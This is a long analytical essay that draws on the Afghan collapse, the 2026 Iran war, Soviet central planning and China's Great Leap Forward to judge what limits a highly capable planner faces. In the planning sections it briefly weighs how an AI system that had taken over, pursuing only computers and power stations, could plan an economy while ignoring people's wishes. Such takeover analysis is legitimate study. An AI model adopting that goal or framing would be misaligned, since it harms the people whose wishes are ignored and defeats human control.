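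Suppose ten garrisons hold a province. The weakest will surrender once the Americans leave, the second after one other garrison has surrendered, the third after two, and so on. All ten will surrender, even though nine would have fought on if the weakest had held. If the other nine had each needed to see at least two surrenders first, only the weakest would have surrendered. An outside observer counting soldiers and guns could not tell the two cases apart.

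Biden announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan on 14 April 2021, and by mid-June the Taliban had taken about 50 of some 400 districts. By mid-July they held half, many of which had given up without resistance. They took their first provincial capital on 6 August, again apparently without a fight, and a week later they had 12 of the 34. Most of the others fell over the next two days as governors and commanders fled, changed sides or made deals. On 15 August President Ashraf Ghani left the country and the Taliban entered Kabul. American officials had estimated in April that the Afghan government might fall within three years, and intelligence analysts had cut this to six months by early July.

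Afghan units also had material reasons to give up. American planners had modeled the Afghan army on their own, so it relied on aircraft and complicated supply lines. The roughly 18,000 contractors who kept these running were among the first to leave. Collins notes that many remote outposts then ran short of food, water and ammunition. But the supply problem had been growing for months, and it does not explain why so many cities surrendered within the same few days. The shortages probably caused the first surrenders, which then gave everyone else a reason to follow. Collins counts the fall of South Vietnam in 1975 as the same type of collapse.

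### Too little resolve, the wrong strategy or an impossible aim

Some former officials blame a lack of resolve. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador in Kabul, told SIGAR that the United States was not beaten but ran out of political will. Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, argued that a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as in South Korea. Such a force might well have kept the Taliban out of Kabul for years. But the aim was a government that could stand on its own, and after 20 years of help the Afghan government could not. A permanent garrison would have hidden this failure without fixing it. The force also probably could not have stayed small, because American casualties had fallen to almost nothing partly as a result of the 2020 Doha agreement, in which the United States promised the Taliban that it would leave.

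Others blame the strategy. For Vietnam the evidence is good, since the bombing made things worse and the Marines did better than the Army. But the Marines' results don't show that the Army would have won the war by copying them. For Afghanistan there is no similar comparison, only arguments about decisions that might have gone differently. Douglas Lute, who worked on the war in the White House, told SIGAR that excluding the Taliban from the 2001 political settlement "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Neumann replied that the Taliban had practically dissolved at the time and that nobody could have been expected to see them as a political force. Several officials thought the invasion of Iraq diverted troops and attention that Afghanistan needed. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network disagreed, because the Americans there were already doing harm.

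SIGAR leans towards the third explanation, that success may never have been possible whatever the strategy or budget. Germany and Japan, the usual counterexamples, already had modern industries and experienced officials when the Americans arrived, and Afghanistan did not. *The Risks of Nation-Building through Military Aid and Intervention* (2022) reports that American military aid has generally not increased the military capacity of the countries that receive it, which suggests the problem is not confined to Afghanistan. SIGAR's interviews are weaker evidence, because officials gave them after the collapse, when failure was bound to look inevitable. Even so, ambassador William Wood, who arrived in Kabul in 2007, recalled thinking in his early days there that "we were kidding ourselves".

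These explanations overlap. A better strategy makes an aim easier to achieve, and more resolve gives a country more time to find one. In Afghanistan, the United States probably could not have achieved its aim with any commitment that American voters would have accepted. In Vietnam, the strategy clearly did harm, but the United States also began with a political disadvantage that firepower could not remove. It had opposed the nationwide elections planned for 1956 partly because it expected the communist leader Ho Chi Minh to win easily.

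### What the United States chose not to do

The United States did not use all the force it had in either war. It never used nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or sent an army to occupy it. In Afghanistan, it had about 100,000 troops at the peak. Former congressman John Tierney told SIGAR that success would have taken 900,000 or a million troops, who would have had to "take over the country, and colonize it".

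With more force, the United States could have killed far more people, and a million soldiers could probably have kept the Taliban out of every Afghan city for as long as they stayed. But neither would have produced an independent government that its own people supported. The defeats show that military capability has limits when the aim is to build such a government. They are much weaker evidence about an attacker who only wants the population dead or out of the way, because the United States never tried to do that.

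Concern for civilians and pressure from voters restrained the United States to some extent, and an actor without scruples or voters would not face those limits. But Dell and Querubin attribute the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam to the risk of total war with the Soviet Union or China, which would have deterred a ruthless attacker too, as long as it had something to lose.

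## The 2026 war with Iran and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by early April, and AI helped find and rank the targets. In early December the war was still going on and Iran's government was still in power. Far fewer ships than before the war were using the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

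AI sharply increased one capability in this war, the speed of finding targets to bomb. American officials stated the goals of the bombing early on, so we can check how far the added speed helped achieve them.

### How AI helped choose the targets

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the US military picks targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. They also build a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets with available weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircrews.

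The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, speeds up several of these steps. It combines radar, images and communications into one picture, proposes targets, suggests which unit and weapon should strike each one, and assesses the damage afterwards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Palantir's system has included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since late 2024. Users can ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike.

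American officials have confirmed that they used AI and that it saved time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans would always decide what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. A day later the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how commanders used a single system, Maven, to go from identifying a target to attacking it.

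Accounts of what Claude did come from unnamed sources. *The Washington Post* cited three people familiar with the system (reprinted in The News, 2026). Two of them said that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Defense One contradicts this, describing Claude as an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By May the Pentagon had barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI, so the reports about Claude cover only the opening campaign.

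It is hard to say how much of the pace was due to AI. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, as saying that the opening strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" in that form without AI. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that about 20 people apparently did work that took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither claim comes from a controlled comparison, but both fit what Cooper said on the record.

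Maven was faster than human analysts but, at least in 2024, less accurate. In military tests that year, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. The 40 percent error rate can't be applied directly to the strikes in Iran, because people reviewed the targets and the software may have improved since the tests.

The number of targets struck is uncertain. The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, but Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* gives 13,000 as the total for American and Israeli forces in the first month. Either way, the figure measures effort, like the bomb tonnage that the Air Force counted in Vietnam.

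One of the first strikes hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence records apparently still showed it as part of the base, although a fence had separated the two for about a decade. People familiar with the strike told the *Post* that the school was on an American target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

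Defense One concludes that the military was choosing targets faster than it could check them. But officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. An out-of-date record could also have misled people working more slowly, though they would have had more time to notice the error.

### What the bombing achieved

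At the start of the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed four aims: to destroy Iran's air force, sink its navy, severely reduce its ability to launch missiles, and destroy its missile and drone factories. Officials also had wider aims. In *Was It Worth It?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June, the historian Max Boot lists changing the regime, destroying the nuclear programme and ending Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

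Michael Froman wrote in October, in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, that the war had achieved much of what Rubio set out. It has done much worse on the wider aims.

| Aim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the navy | Froman accepts that Iran's fleet is sunk, but Iran was still using sea drones to lay mines in late November | Largely achieved |
| Destroy the air force | Froman finds Iran's forces weaker "by any measure" but does not discuss aircraft separately | Probably largely achieved |
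| Severely reduce missile launching | Froman calls the missile forces significantly degraded; Boot wrote in June that most missiles and drones had survived | Partly achieved |
| Destroy the factories | The White House counted 1,450 industrial targets struck, which does not show how much production stopped | Unclear |
| Overthrow the regime | The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many commanders, but the regime survived | Failed |
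| End the nuclear programme | As of June, Iran was not believed to have enriched uranium for a year, but it kept an estimated 11 tons of enriched material | Partly achieved, mostly by strikes in June 2025 |
| End support for armed groups abroad | Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen attacked Riyadh's airport in October, killing more than a dozen people | Failed |

This roughly matches Sullivan's finding that strong states do better when they only need to destroy something. But the missiles show that even a brute-force aim can be hard to achieve if the other side hides the targets. Iran's Shahed attack drones are small, easy to conceal and quick to launch, so Iran could keep firing them throughout the bombing.

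### How Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz

Iran could not defeat the US Navy, but it could make shipowners afraid to send their ships through the strait. About 138 ships a day used it before the war. If Iran had hit one in a hundred of them, it would have hit more than one a day, and few owners would accept that risk to their crews and cargoes. To bring the ships back, the United States has to stop almost every attack, because a few successful ones are enough to keep owners away.

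Defending against the attacks was also expensive. The most common Shahed costs about $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $3.4 million, roughly 97 times as much. According to Boot, the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days. At that price they cost about $5.8 billion, enough to buy about 165,000 Shaheds. Many of the Patriots were presumably aimed at Iran's missiles, for which they make more sense, but before the war the United States had no cheap defence against drones.

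With relatively few missiles, drones and mines, Iran cut traffic through the strait to a trickle, which hurt the world economy. The average petrol price in the United States peaked at $4.56 a gallon, fertiliser prices rose by about 47 percent, and the World Bank cut its forecast for global growth in 2026 to 2.5 percent. By mid-June, Moody's Analytics put the cost to American consumers and taxpayers at about $132 billion. Boot thinks the energy crisis forced President Donald Trump to stop the war before achieving his wider aims. This is the political vulnerability that Mack described in 1975, except that American voters felt this war mainly through prices rather than casualties.

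According to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026), the US military had for decades considered the Strait of Hormuz the main risk of a war with Iran. Yet two officials familiar with the planning told NBC News that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, and could probably have prevented the closure by placing naval forces there from the start. The failure therefore seems to have come from poor judgement by senior leaders rather than a lack of information.

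### From the June memorandum to December

The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire in April. Talks in Pakistan that month failed, and Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely while keeping a naval blockade of Iran. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. The United States promised to waive and later lift sanctions, release frozen Iranian money and provide a $300 billion reconstruction fund. In return, Iran promised free passage through the strait, but only for 60 days. The memorandum left limits on the nuclear programme to later negotiations.

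It began to fail within days. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that the two sides exchanged strikes in late June and then agreed to stop. Brennan's *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the United States hit more than 80 targets on 7 July after attacks on ships. The next day Trump declared the ceasefire over, and on 14 July the United States resumed its blockade.

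American strikes paused in August, when Iran and Oman discussed a temporary shipping corridor and joint mine clearance. The strikes resumed on 30 August with an attack on Iranian minelaying forces. On 10 September only seven vessels crossed the strait, according to Reuters' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026). Two weeks later American and Iranian negotiators were in New York discussing a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end the blockade, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

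In mid-October there was still no deal. By Froman's count, 21 American service members had died, up from 13 in June. Fuel prices had also led Trump to agree with Russian President Vladimir Putin to allow sales of millions of barrels of Russian diesel, which gave Russia more money for its war in Ukraine. Iranian strikes had damaged American bases in the Gulf. The United States had withdrawn some forces from those bases but had sent a third aircraft carrier group to the region.

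Trump's Republican Party did badly in the midterm elections in early November. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) attributes this partly to voters' anger about the war and the resulting fuel and living costs.

By then Iran's hold on the oil market may have been weakening. On 13 November, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that oil markets were starting to recover, although traffic through the strait was still about 65 percent below its pre-war level. On 26 November, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that more tankers were getting through despite the danger.

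A week later, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) gave a far lower figure, equal to about eight ships a day. This figure probably understates traffic because it includes only ships that broadcast their position, and others may have switched off their transponders to avoid attack.

Iran was under pressure too. By late November the blockade had left no Iranian oil at sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian attacks in Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman*. On 28 November Iran's army chief said restrictions on shipping would continue until the United States accepted Iran's peace terms. CENTCOM denies that the strait is closed and says ships are passing through under American protection.

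On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to break the blockade, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. Yet on 3 December Vice President JD Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, who were acting as go-betweens, to agree on a consistent message to Iran.

Qatar had proposed an interim deal in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets. Iran would admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites and then reopen the strait under its agreement with Oman, which the Americans reject. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was "no trust" but diplomacy was still possible, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Between 4 and 6 December, British maritime authorities recorded five attacks on tankers in the region.

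### Did Iran come out ahead?

Shuker and Milburn wrote in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". They argue that it had prepared for this kind of war since 2005, when the Revolutionary Guards, its main military force, adopted a decentralised command structure that could survive the loss of senior leaders. Iran then only had to hold out while it made the war more damaging for everyone else. In their view, it entered the ceasefire talks with more leverage than it had before the war.

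James Jeffrey, a former American ambassador, argues the opposite in The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War*, published on 25 June. He concedes that the United States and Israel missed many of their objectives. But he assesses the conflict from October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and concludes that nearly three years of fighting left Iran much weaker and America's position in the region far stronger.

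These verdicts are partly compatible, because Iran could have lost much of its military strength and still have found a powerful way to hurt its opponents. Later events have weakened both verdicts. The United States resumed its blockade on the day Shuker and Milburn's article appeared, and Iran has not been able to end it. Jeffrey hoped the war would lead to a lasting ceasefire, but the ceasefire broke down within two weeks.

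By early December each side could do the other serious economic harm, but neither had got the other to accept its terms. Iran was clearly weaker militarily than before the war, but also harder for the United States to ignore. It is too early to say which will matter more.

### What faster targeting did not speed up

AI shortened the time between collecting information and producing a list of targets. If Jones is right, it also made possible the size and speed of the opening attack, which included the strikes that killed Khamenei.

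Identifying targets faster is of limited use to a military that is running out of missiles. The Army used its entire stock of the new Precision Strike Missile, and the United States used more than half of its pre-war Patriots. Replacing the munitions could take up to six years.

The Americans also could not use faster targeting to find out what Iran would accept, make shipowners feel safe or persuade Iran to give up its uranium. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said that "targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy". Joshi described the campaign as "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims.

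AI did not cause that gap, since the United States had the same trouble turning battlefield success into political results in Iraq and Afghanistan. There is also no evidence that slower targeting would have kept the strait open or produced a better agreement. People chose the aims of the war and decided how to prepare for a closure of the strait, so the war's outcome is weak evidence of how well an AI system would have done if it had made those decisions.

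## Soviet economic planning and the limits of computation

From 1928 until shortly before it broke up in 1991, the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by central plan. The state owned nearly all the factories, and officials in Moscow decided what each factory should make and who should receive it. By the 1970s growth had slowed sharply, and shoppers queued for ordinary goods while warehouses held unwanted ones.

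Economists had argued since 1920 about whether such planning could work, and partly about whether the calculations were too hard. If that was the main problem, a planner with much more thinking power might have succeeded. The Soviet case is therefore more relevant to superhuman intelligence than a war in which one side merely had more soldiers.

### How planners balanced the economy

The State Planning Committee, known as Gosplan, drew up a table called a material balance for each important product. It listed where the product would come from, such as factories, imports and stocks, and where it would go, such as other factories, building sites, shops and exports. The two totals had to match.

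Changing one target upset many of these tables. Suppose a ton of steel takes a ton of coal to make, and a ton of coal takes 100 kilograms of steel for rails, pit props and machinery. If the government wants another 90,000 tons of steel for tractors, the mines must dig another 90,000 tons of coal, which takes 9,000 tons of steel. Making that steel takes another 9,000 tons of coal, and so on. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the total comes to 100,000 extra tons of each product. Planners who stopped after adding the first 90,000 tons of each would leave the tractor factories 9,000 tons of steel short.

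In reality coal also takes electricity and railway wagons, which had balances of their own. Planners working by hand had time for only a few rounds. They often closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to manage with less, or by cutting supplies to low-priority industries such as clothing.

Even the mathematicians who later tried to help spent much of their time fixing bad data. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016) mentions a researcher who complained that cleaning the data took 90 percent of his time and modelling only 10 percent.

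### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not make sensible choices, however good their intentions. One of his examples was a railway. A tunnel through a hill might take more engineers and explosives, while a route around it takes more land and steel. A private company can compare the two in money. If the state owns all the land and machinery, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and the planners are "groping in the dark".

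The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would start with any set of prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up until supply matched demand. State factories would use these prices to decide what to make and how.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, shifted the argument to local knowledge. He gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. The shipper's knowledge is useful only briefly, and it disappears when a statistician adds the ships into a national total. Hayek concluded that many decisions had to be left to the "man on the spot".

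People learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the old objections obsolete because they could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age, prone to booms and slumps. But he conceded that some economic problems would be too complex for any computer, and that the market could handle more of them.

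Lange was answering the claim that there were too many equations to solve. Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could even write the equations down, because the numbers in them are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. A faster computer does not help with that unless it can also collect the numbers.

### Kantorovich's linear programming

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a more powerful method, linear programming, in 1939, after a plywood trust asked for help dividing work among its machines. The method finds the best plan when resources are limited and each unit of output always takes the same inputs.

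Suppose a factory has 900 metres of cloth and 600 hours of labour. A coat takes 3 metres and 4 hours, and a blanket takes 3 metres and 1 hour. If the planners think a coat is worth two blankets, they want to make 2*c* + *b* as large as possible, where *c* is the number of coats and *b* the number of blankets. The limits are:

- cloth: 3*c* + 3*b* ≤ 900
- labour: 4*c* + *b* ≤ 600

Making only blankets gives 300 of them but leaves half the labour unused. Making only coats gives 150, also worth 300 blankets, but leaves half the cloth unused. The best plan is to make 100 coats and 200 blankets, which uses all the cloth and labour and is worth 400 blankets.

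The method also produces shadow prices, which show how much a little more of each resource would add to the plan. With three more hours of labour, the factory could make one more coat and one fewer blanket, a gain worth one blanket. An hour of labour is therefore worth a third of a blanket. By a similar calculation, a metre of cloth is worth two-ninths of a blanket. A new way of cutting that saves nine metres of cloth but takes three extra hours is worth adopting, because it saves two blankets' worth of cloth for one blanket's worth of labour.

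This partly answers Mises, because it lets planners compare costs without a market. But they still have to decide what a coat is worth. If they value it at five blankets, the factory should make only coats.

### How fast the calculation grows

The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked whether anyone could use Kantorovich's method to plan a whole country (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). For the best general methods then available, the guaranteed maximum number of steps grew roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>, where *n* is the number of quantities the plan has to set. Ten times as many quantities could take about 3,200 times as much computation, and a thousand times as many could take about 30 billion times as much.

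According to the economist Alec Nove, whom Shalizi quotes, the Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and even under Shalizi's assumption the calculation would take about a thousand years.

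Accepting a rougher answer would save little time, because precision has only a small effect on the number of steps. Calculating only the prices and letting factories do the rest would not help either, since Shalizi knew of no method for finding the prices that was faster than computing the whole plan.

Supporters of planning had already published a much more optimistic estimate. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) considered an economy with 10 million products and a supercomputer from the mid-1980s. They asked how much of each product the economy must make to deliver a given list of final goods, as in the steel and coal example. The standard method would have taken about 1.5 million years.

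Starting with a guess and improving it 20 times cuts the calculation time to about three years. Most entries in the table of inputs are zero, since a loaf of bread, for example, needs no ball bearings. If each product has about 100 direct inputs and the computer also skips the zeros, the calculation takes 17 minutes.

Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, responded to a similar argument in Paul Cockshott's 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. He objected that the method solves a different and much easier problem than finding the best plan. It can add up the cloth and labour needed for 100 coats and 200 blankets, but it cannot determine whether that is the best combination. It also assumes that planners have already picked one way of making each product. Shalizi is right, so the 17 minutes does not estimate how long finding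 the best plan would take.

Sparse, approximate methods have since become much better at the harder problem too. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested one on eleven very large linear programs. These ranged in size from 125 million to 6.3 billion nonzero entries, each of which records that one quantity affects one limit. The method came within 1 percent of the best possible result on eight of the eleven, taking at most six days on a single machine.

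If each of 12 million Soviet products had 100 inputs, the plan would have about 1.2 billion nonzero entries, well within this range. With a thousand locations, it would have 1.2 trillion, about 190 times as many as the largest test problem. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the time further by spreading the same kind of calculation over several graphics processors.

This doesn't prove that a national plan would be solvable, because some problems need many more steps than others of the same size. Rough answers can also mislead. Applegate and colleagues report that another fast method, run on a model of the Irish electricity grid, stopped after 40 seconds with a result more than 13 percent off.

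Some critics have posed the still harder problem of distributing goods among individual consumers according to their tastes. Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to do this for 80,000 goods and six billion people. Cottrell replied in 2021 that a better method would take about five minutes on a single supercomputer.

In *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (2023), Cwik and Engelhardt pointed out that Cottrell had ignored how goods affect each other's usefulness. A baseball bat, for example, is more useful to somebody who has a ball. They concluded that computers are still too slow to find the ideal distribution of goods. But by their formula, calculating everyone's satisfaction once with 80,000 goods would take about two minutes on a machine as fast as the best of that time, so their conclusion seems to depend on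 a real economy having far more goods. Cottrell also noted that no market finds the ideal distribution either.

Fixed costs are a more serious problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and an aircraft whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, so costs do not rise in proportion to output, and linear programming does not apply. Planners can still look for good solutions, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly.

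Modern computing has probably removed most of the computational obstacle to a plan that treats the Soviet Union as one place and ignores fixed costs. A plan covering every place and date remains much harder to compute, but a planner wouldn't need a perfect plan to do better than Gosplan did by hand.

### What a faster computer would not fix

Soviet managers often had good reason to lie to the planners. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month and has a target of 100. A manager who delivers 120 gets a bonus, but the planners now know what the factory can do and raise next year's target to 120. After that, any broken machine or late delivery means missing the target. A manager who delivers 102 also gets a bonus and keeps the spare capacity.

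Soviet planners raised targets after good results and rarely lowered them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it is a form of the principal-agent problem that the Americans had in Afghanistan. Planners knew that managers hid capacity, so they raised targets by guesswork, which most hurt the managers who had reported honestly.

Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical remedy for managers lying to planners. This is a little too pessimistic, because economists have designed payment rules that reward managers most for reporting honestly, under certain conditions. However, the planners would also have to convince managers that they wouldn't use an honest report against them the following year. A more capable planner could check the reports against electricity use or film from the factory floor, and might catch many of the lies. But managers would still have little reason to look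 for better ways of working if every improvement brought a higher target.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described another problem, the soft budget constraint, which arises when a firm expects the state to cover its losses. Such a firm has little reason to save materials and good reason to hoard them in case supplies run out, so it asks for as much as it can get. Soft budget constraints also undermine Lange's trial-and-error prices, because raising the price of steel does not reduce demand from a factory whose managers know the government will pay.

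The state could threaten to close firms that lost money, but managers did not believe the threat because closing a firm would put its workers out of a job and leave other factories without parts. Governments in market economies have the same problem with large banks. Better calculation cannot make such a threat credible.

Planners also have to decide which goals the economy should serve. Linear programming needs a relative value for every product, and nobody has real opinions about the value of 12 million products. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose them. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would fill in the details, which also involve choosing between people with different needs.

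A private firm has an easier task because it can aim for profit and learn from what sells. Shalizi adds that the market's way of weighing people's wishes is also questionable, since it gives more weight to those with more money.

This last problem is less of an obstacle for an AI system pursuing its own goals. Gosplan had to choose among the wishes of more than 200 million people, whereas an AI system that had taken over could ignore those wishes.

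### Why the Soviet Union did not build Glushkov's network

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for managing the economy. Thousands of terminals in factories and offices would send data to regional centres, which would connect to a main centre in Moscow. In *Red Plenty*, the novel about Soviet planning that prompted Shalizi's essay, an economist is delighted by a calculation that such a scheme would take a hundred million years to produce a plan.

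The real plan ran into trouble mainly for political reasons. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan both wanted to control economic data, and the finance ministry opposed the full project when the leadership considered it in 1970. Ministries preferred to build their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. A shared network would have let outsiders see what each ministry was hiding and given whoever ran it great influence.

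The network might have worked poorly even if the government had built it, since factories could have sent false figures by cable as easily as on paper. But the episode shows that people inside a system can block a tool that would make its leaders more capable.

### Does AI change the debate?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and it lets the headquarters consider far more data at once. For example, Walmart's head office can use sales records to learn things about local customers that only a shopkeeper once knew.

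The model compares central with local ownership of a business that has a headquarters and two local managers. Central ownership is sure to produce more value if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates everything, and α is the share of the uncoordinated gain that the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes extra effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

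This applies only when the managers' knowledge can be moved to headquarters. Otherwise, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. A version with many managers also includes limits on how much headquarters can attend to. With 100 managers and the same α, the required λ falls from about 2.4 to 1.2 when headquarters handles all the sites instead of half.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite firms that have centralised to support their argument. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But a firm like this buys its ingredients at market prices, loses customers if its cookies are bad and can go bankrupt. These examples show that planning can work inside a market, which Hayek's critics and most of his supporters already accepted.

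Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention limits, such as rare situations with little data. They add that AI systems may make the economy harder to predict, so a planner's task could get harder as its abilities grow.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could have the opposite effect. A restaurant chain keeps much of its knowledge, such as how to forecast demand and manage supplies, at headquarters. If AI gave every restaurant owner that expertise, fewer would need to join a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many people have access to the best systems.

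*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 industries and 140 firms. Performance was measured by a loss score that combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market.

However, the test heavily favoured the planner, as Fernández Salguero acknowledges. The planner could see which industries supplied which others, and the market firms could not. In one typical simulation, about 41 percent of industries had no firm at all, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Penalties in the simulation also made lying to the planner unprofitable, but Fernández Salguero notes that this does not show they would deter other kinds of lies. The result is therefore very weak evidence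 that AI planning would beat a real market.

These papers make it more plausible that an AI system could collect and use much of the knowledge that Gosplan lacked. None of them tests an AI planner against real managers whose careers depend on what it learns.

### What planning achieved

Soviet leaders did achieve some of their main goals. Steel production roughly quadrupled between 1928 and 1940, and a mostly peasant country became a major industrial power. In 1941 the government moved more than a thousand factories east, out of reach of the German army. The following year the Soviet Union built about four times as many tanks as Germany, although the invasion had left its economy smaller than Germany's.

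Millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933 after the state took grain from the peasants to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. Economists still disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have industrialised as fast without central planning. During the Second World War, it also received large amounts of food, trucks and metals from the United States and Britain.

Planning worked best when the leaders wanted large amounts of a few things and were willing to let everything else run short. If tanks had priority, planners did not need to know what 12 million products were worth, and counting tanks was much easier than judging the quality of shoes. Much of the technology already existed abroad, so planners could copy it. During the war, most managers and workers also wanted the plan to succeed because they feared a German victory.

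An AI system whose only goal was more computers and power stations, whatever happened to consumers, would face a problem more like that of Soviet planners in 1942 than in the 1970s. With good data, modern computers could probably do most of the arithmetic. But the system would still depend on people to run the mines and factories, and to report honestly on them, until machines could do that work.

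## China's Great Leap Forward

Between 1959 and 1961 China had the largest famine on record. It followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, which Mao Zedong, chairman of the ruling Communist Party, launched in 1958. Whereas Soviet factory managers had tended to hide how much they could produce, Chinese officials during the Leap reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain from the peasants based on those reports.

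### How the state took over farming

About 80 percent of Chinese people worked in agriculture. By the end of 1958, the party had put nearly all peasants into people's communes, which averaged about 5,000 households each. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, and the government banned them from storing grain, selling it privately or moving away. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) point out in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that this left the central government as the only insurer against a bad harvest.

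The party then moved workers out of farming. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them went into rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, where many melted down pots and tools in small furnaces. About 3 million of the 11 million tons of steel that China counted in 1958 were unusable.

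Officials also ordered the remaining farmers to plough much deeper than usual, which can bring poor soil to the surface, and to plant seedlings so close together that they competed for light and water. Many experienced farmers could see that this would fail, but objecting was dangerous. The communes also did not pay people more for extra work.

### Harvests on paper and in the fields

In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 15 tons per hectare. Others quickly claimed higher yields, up to 64 tons by September. Claims for rice rose from 25 tons per hectare in July to 453 tons in September, more than 60 times what Chinese rice farmers get today.

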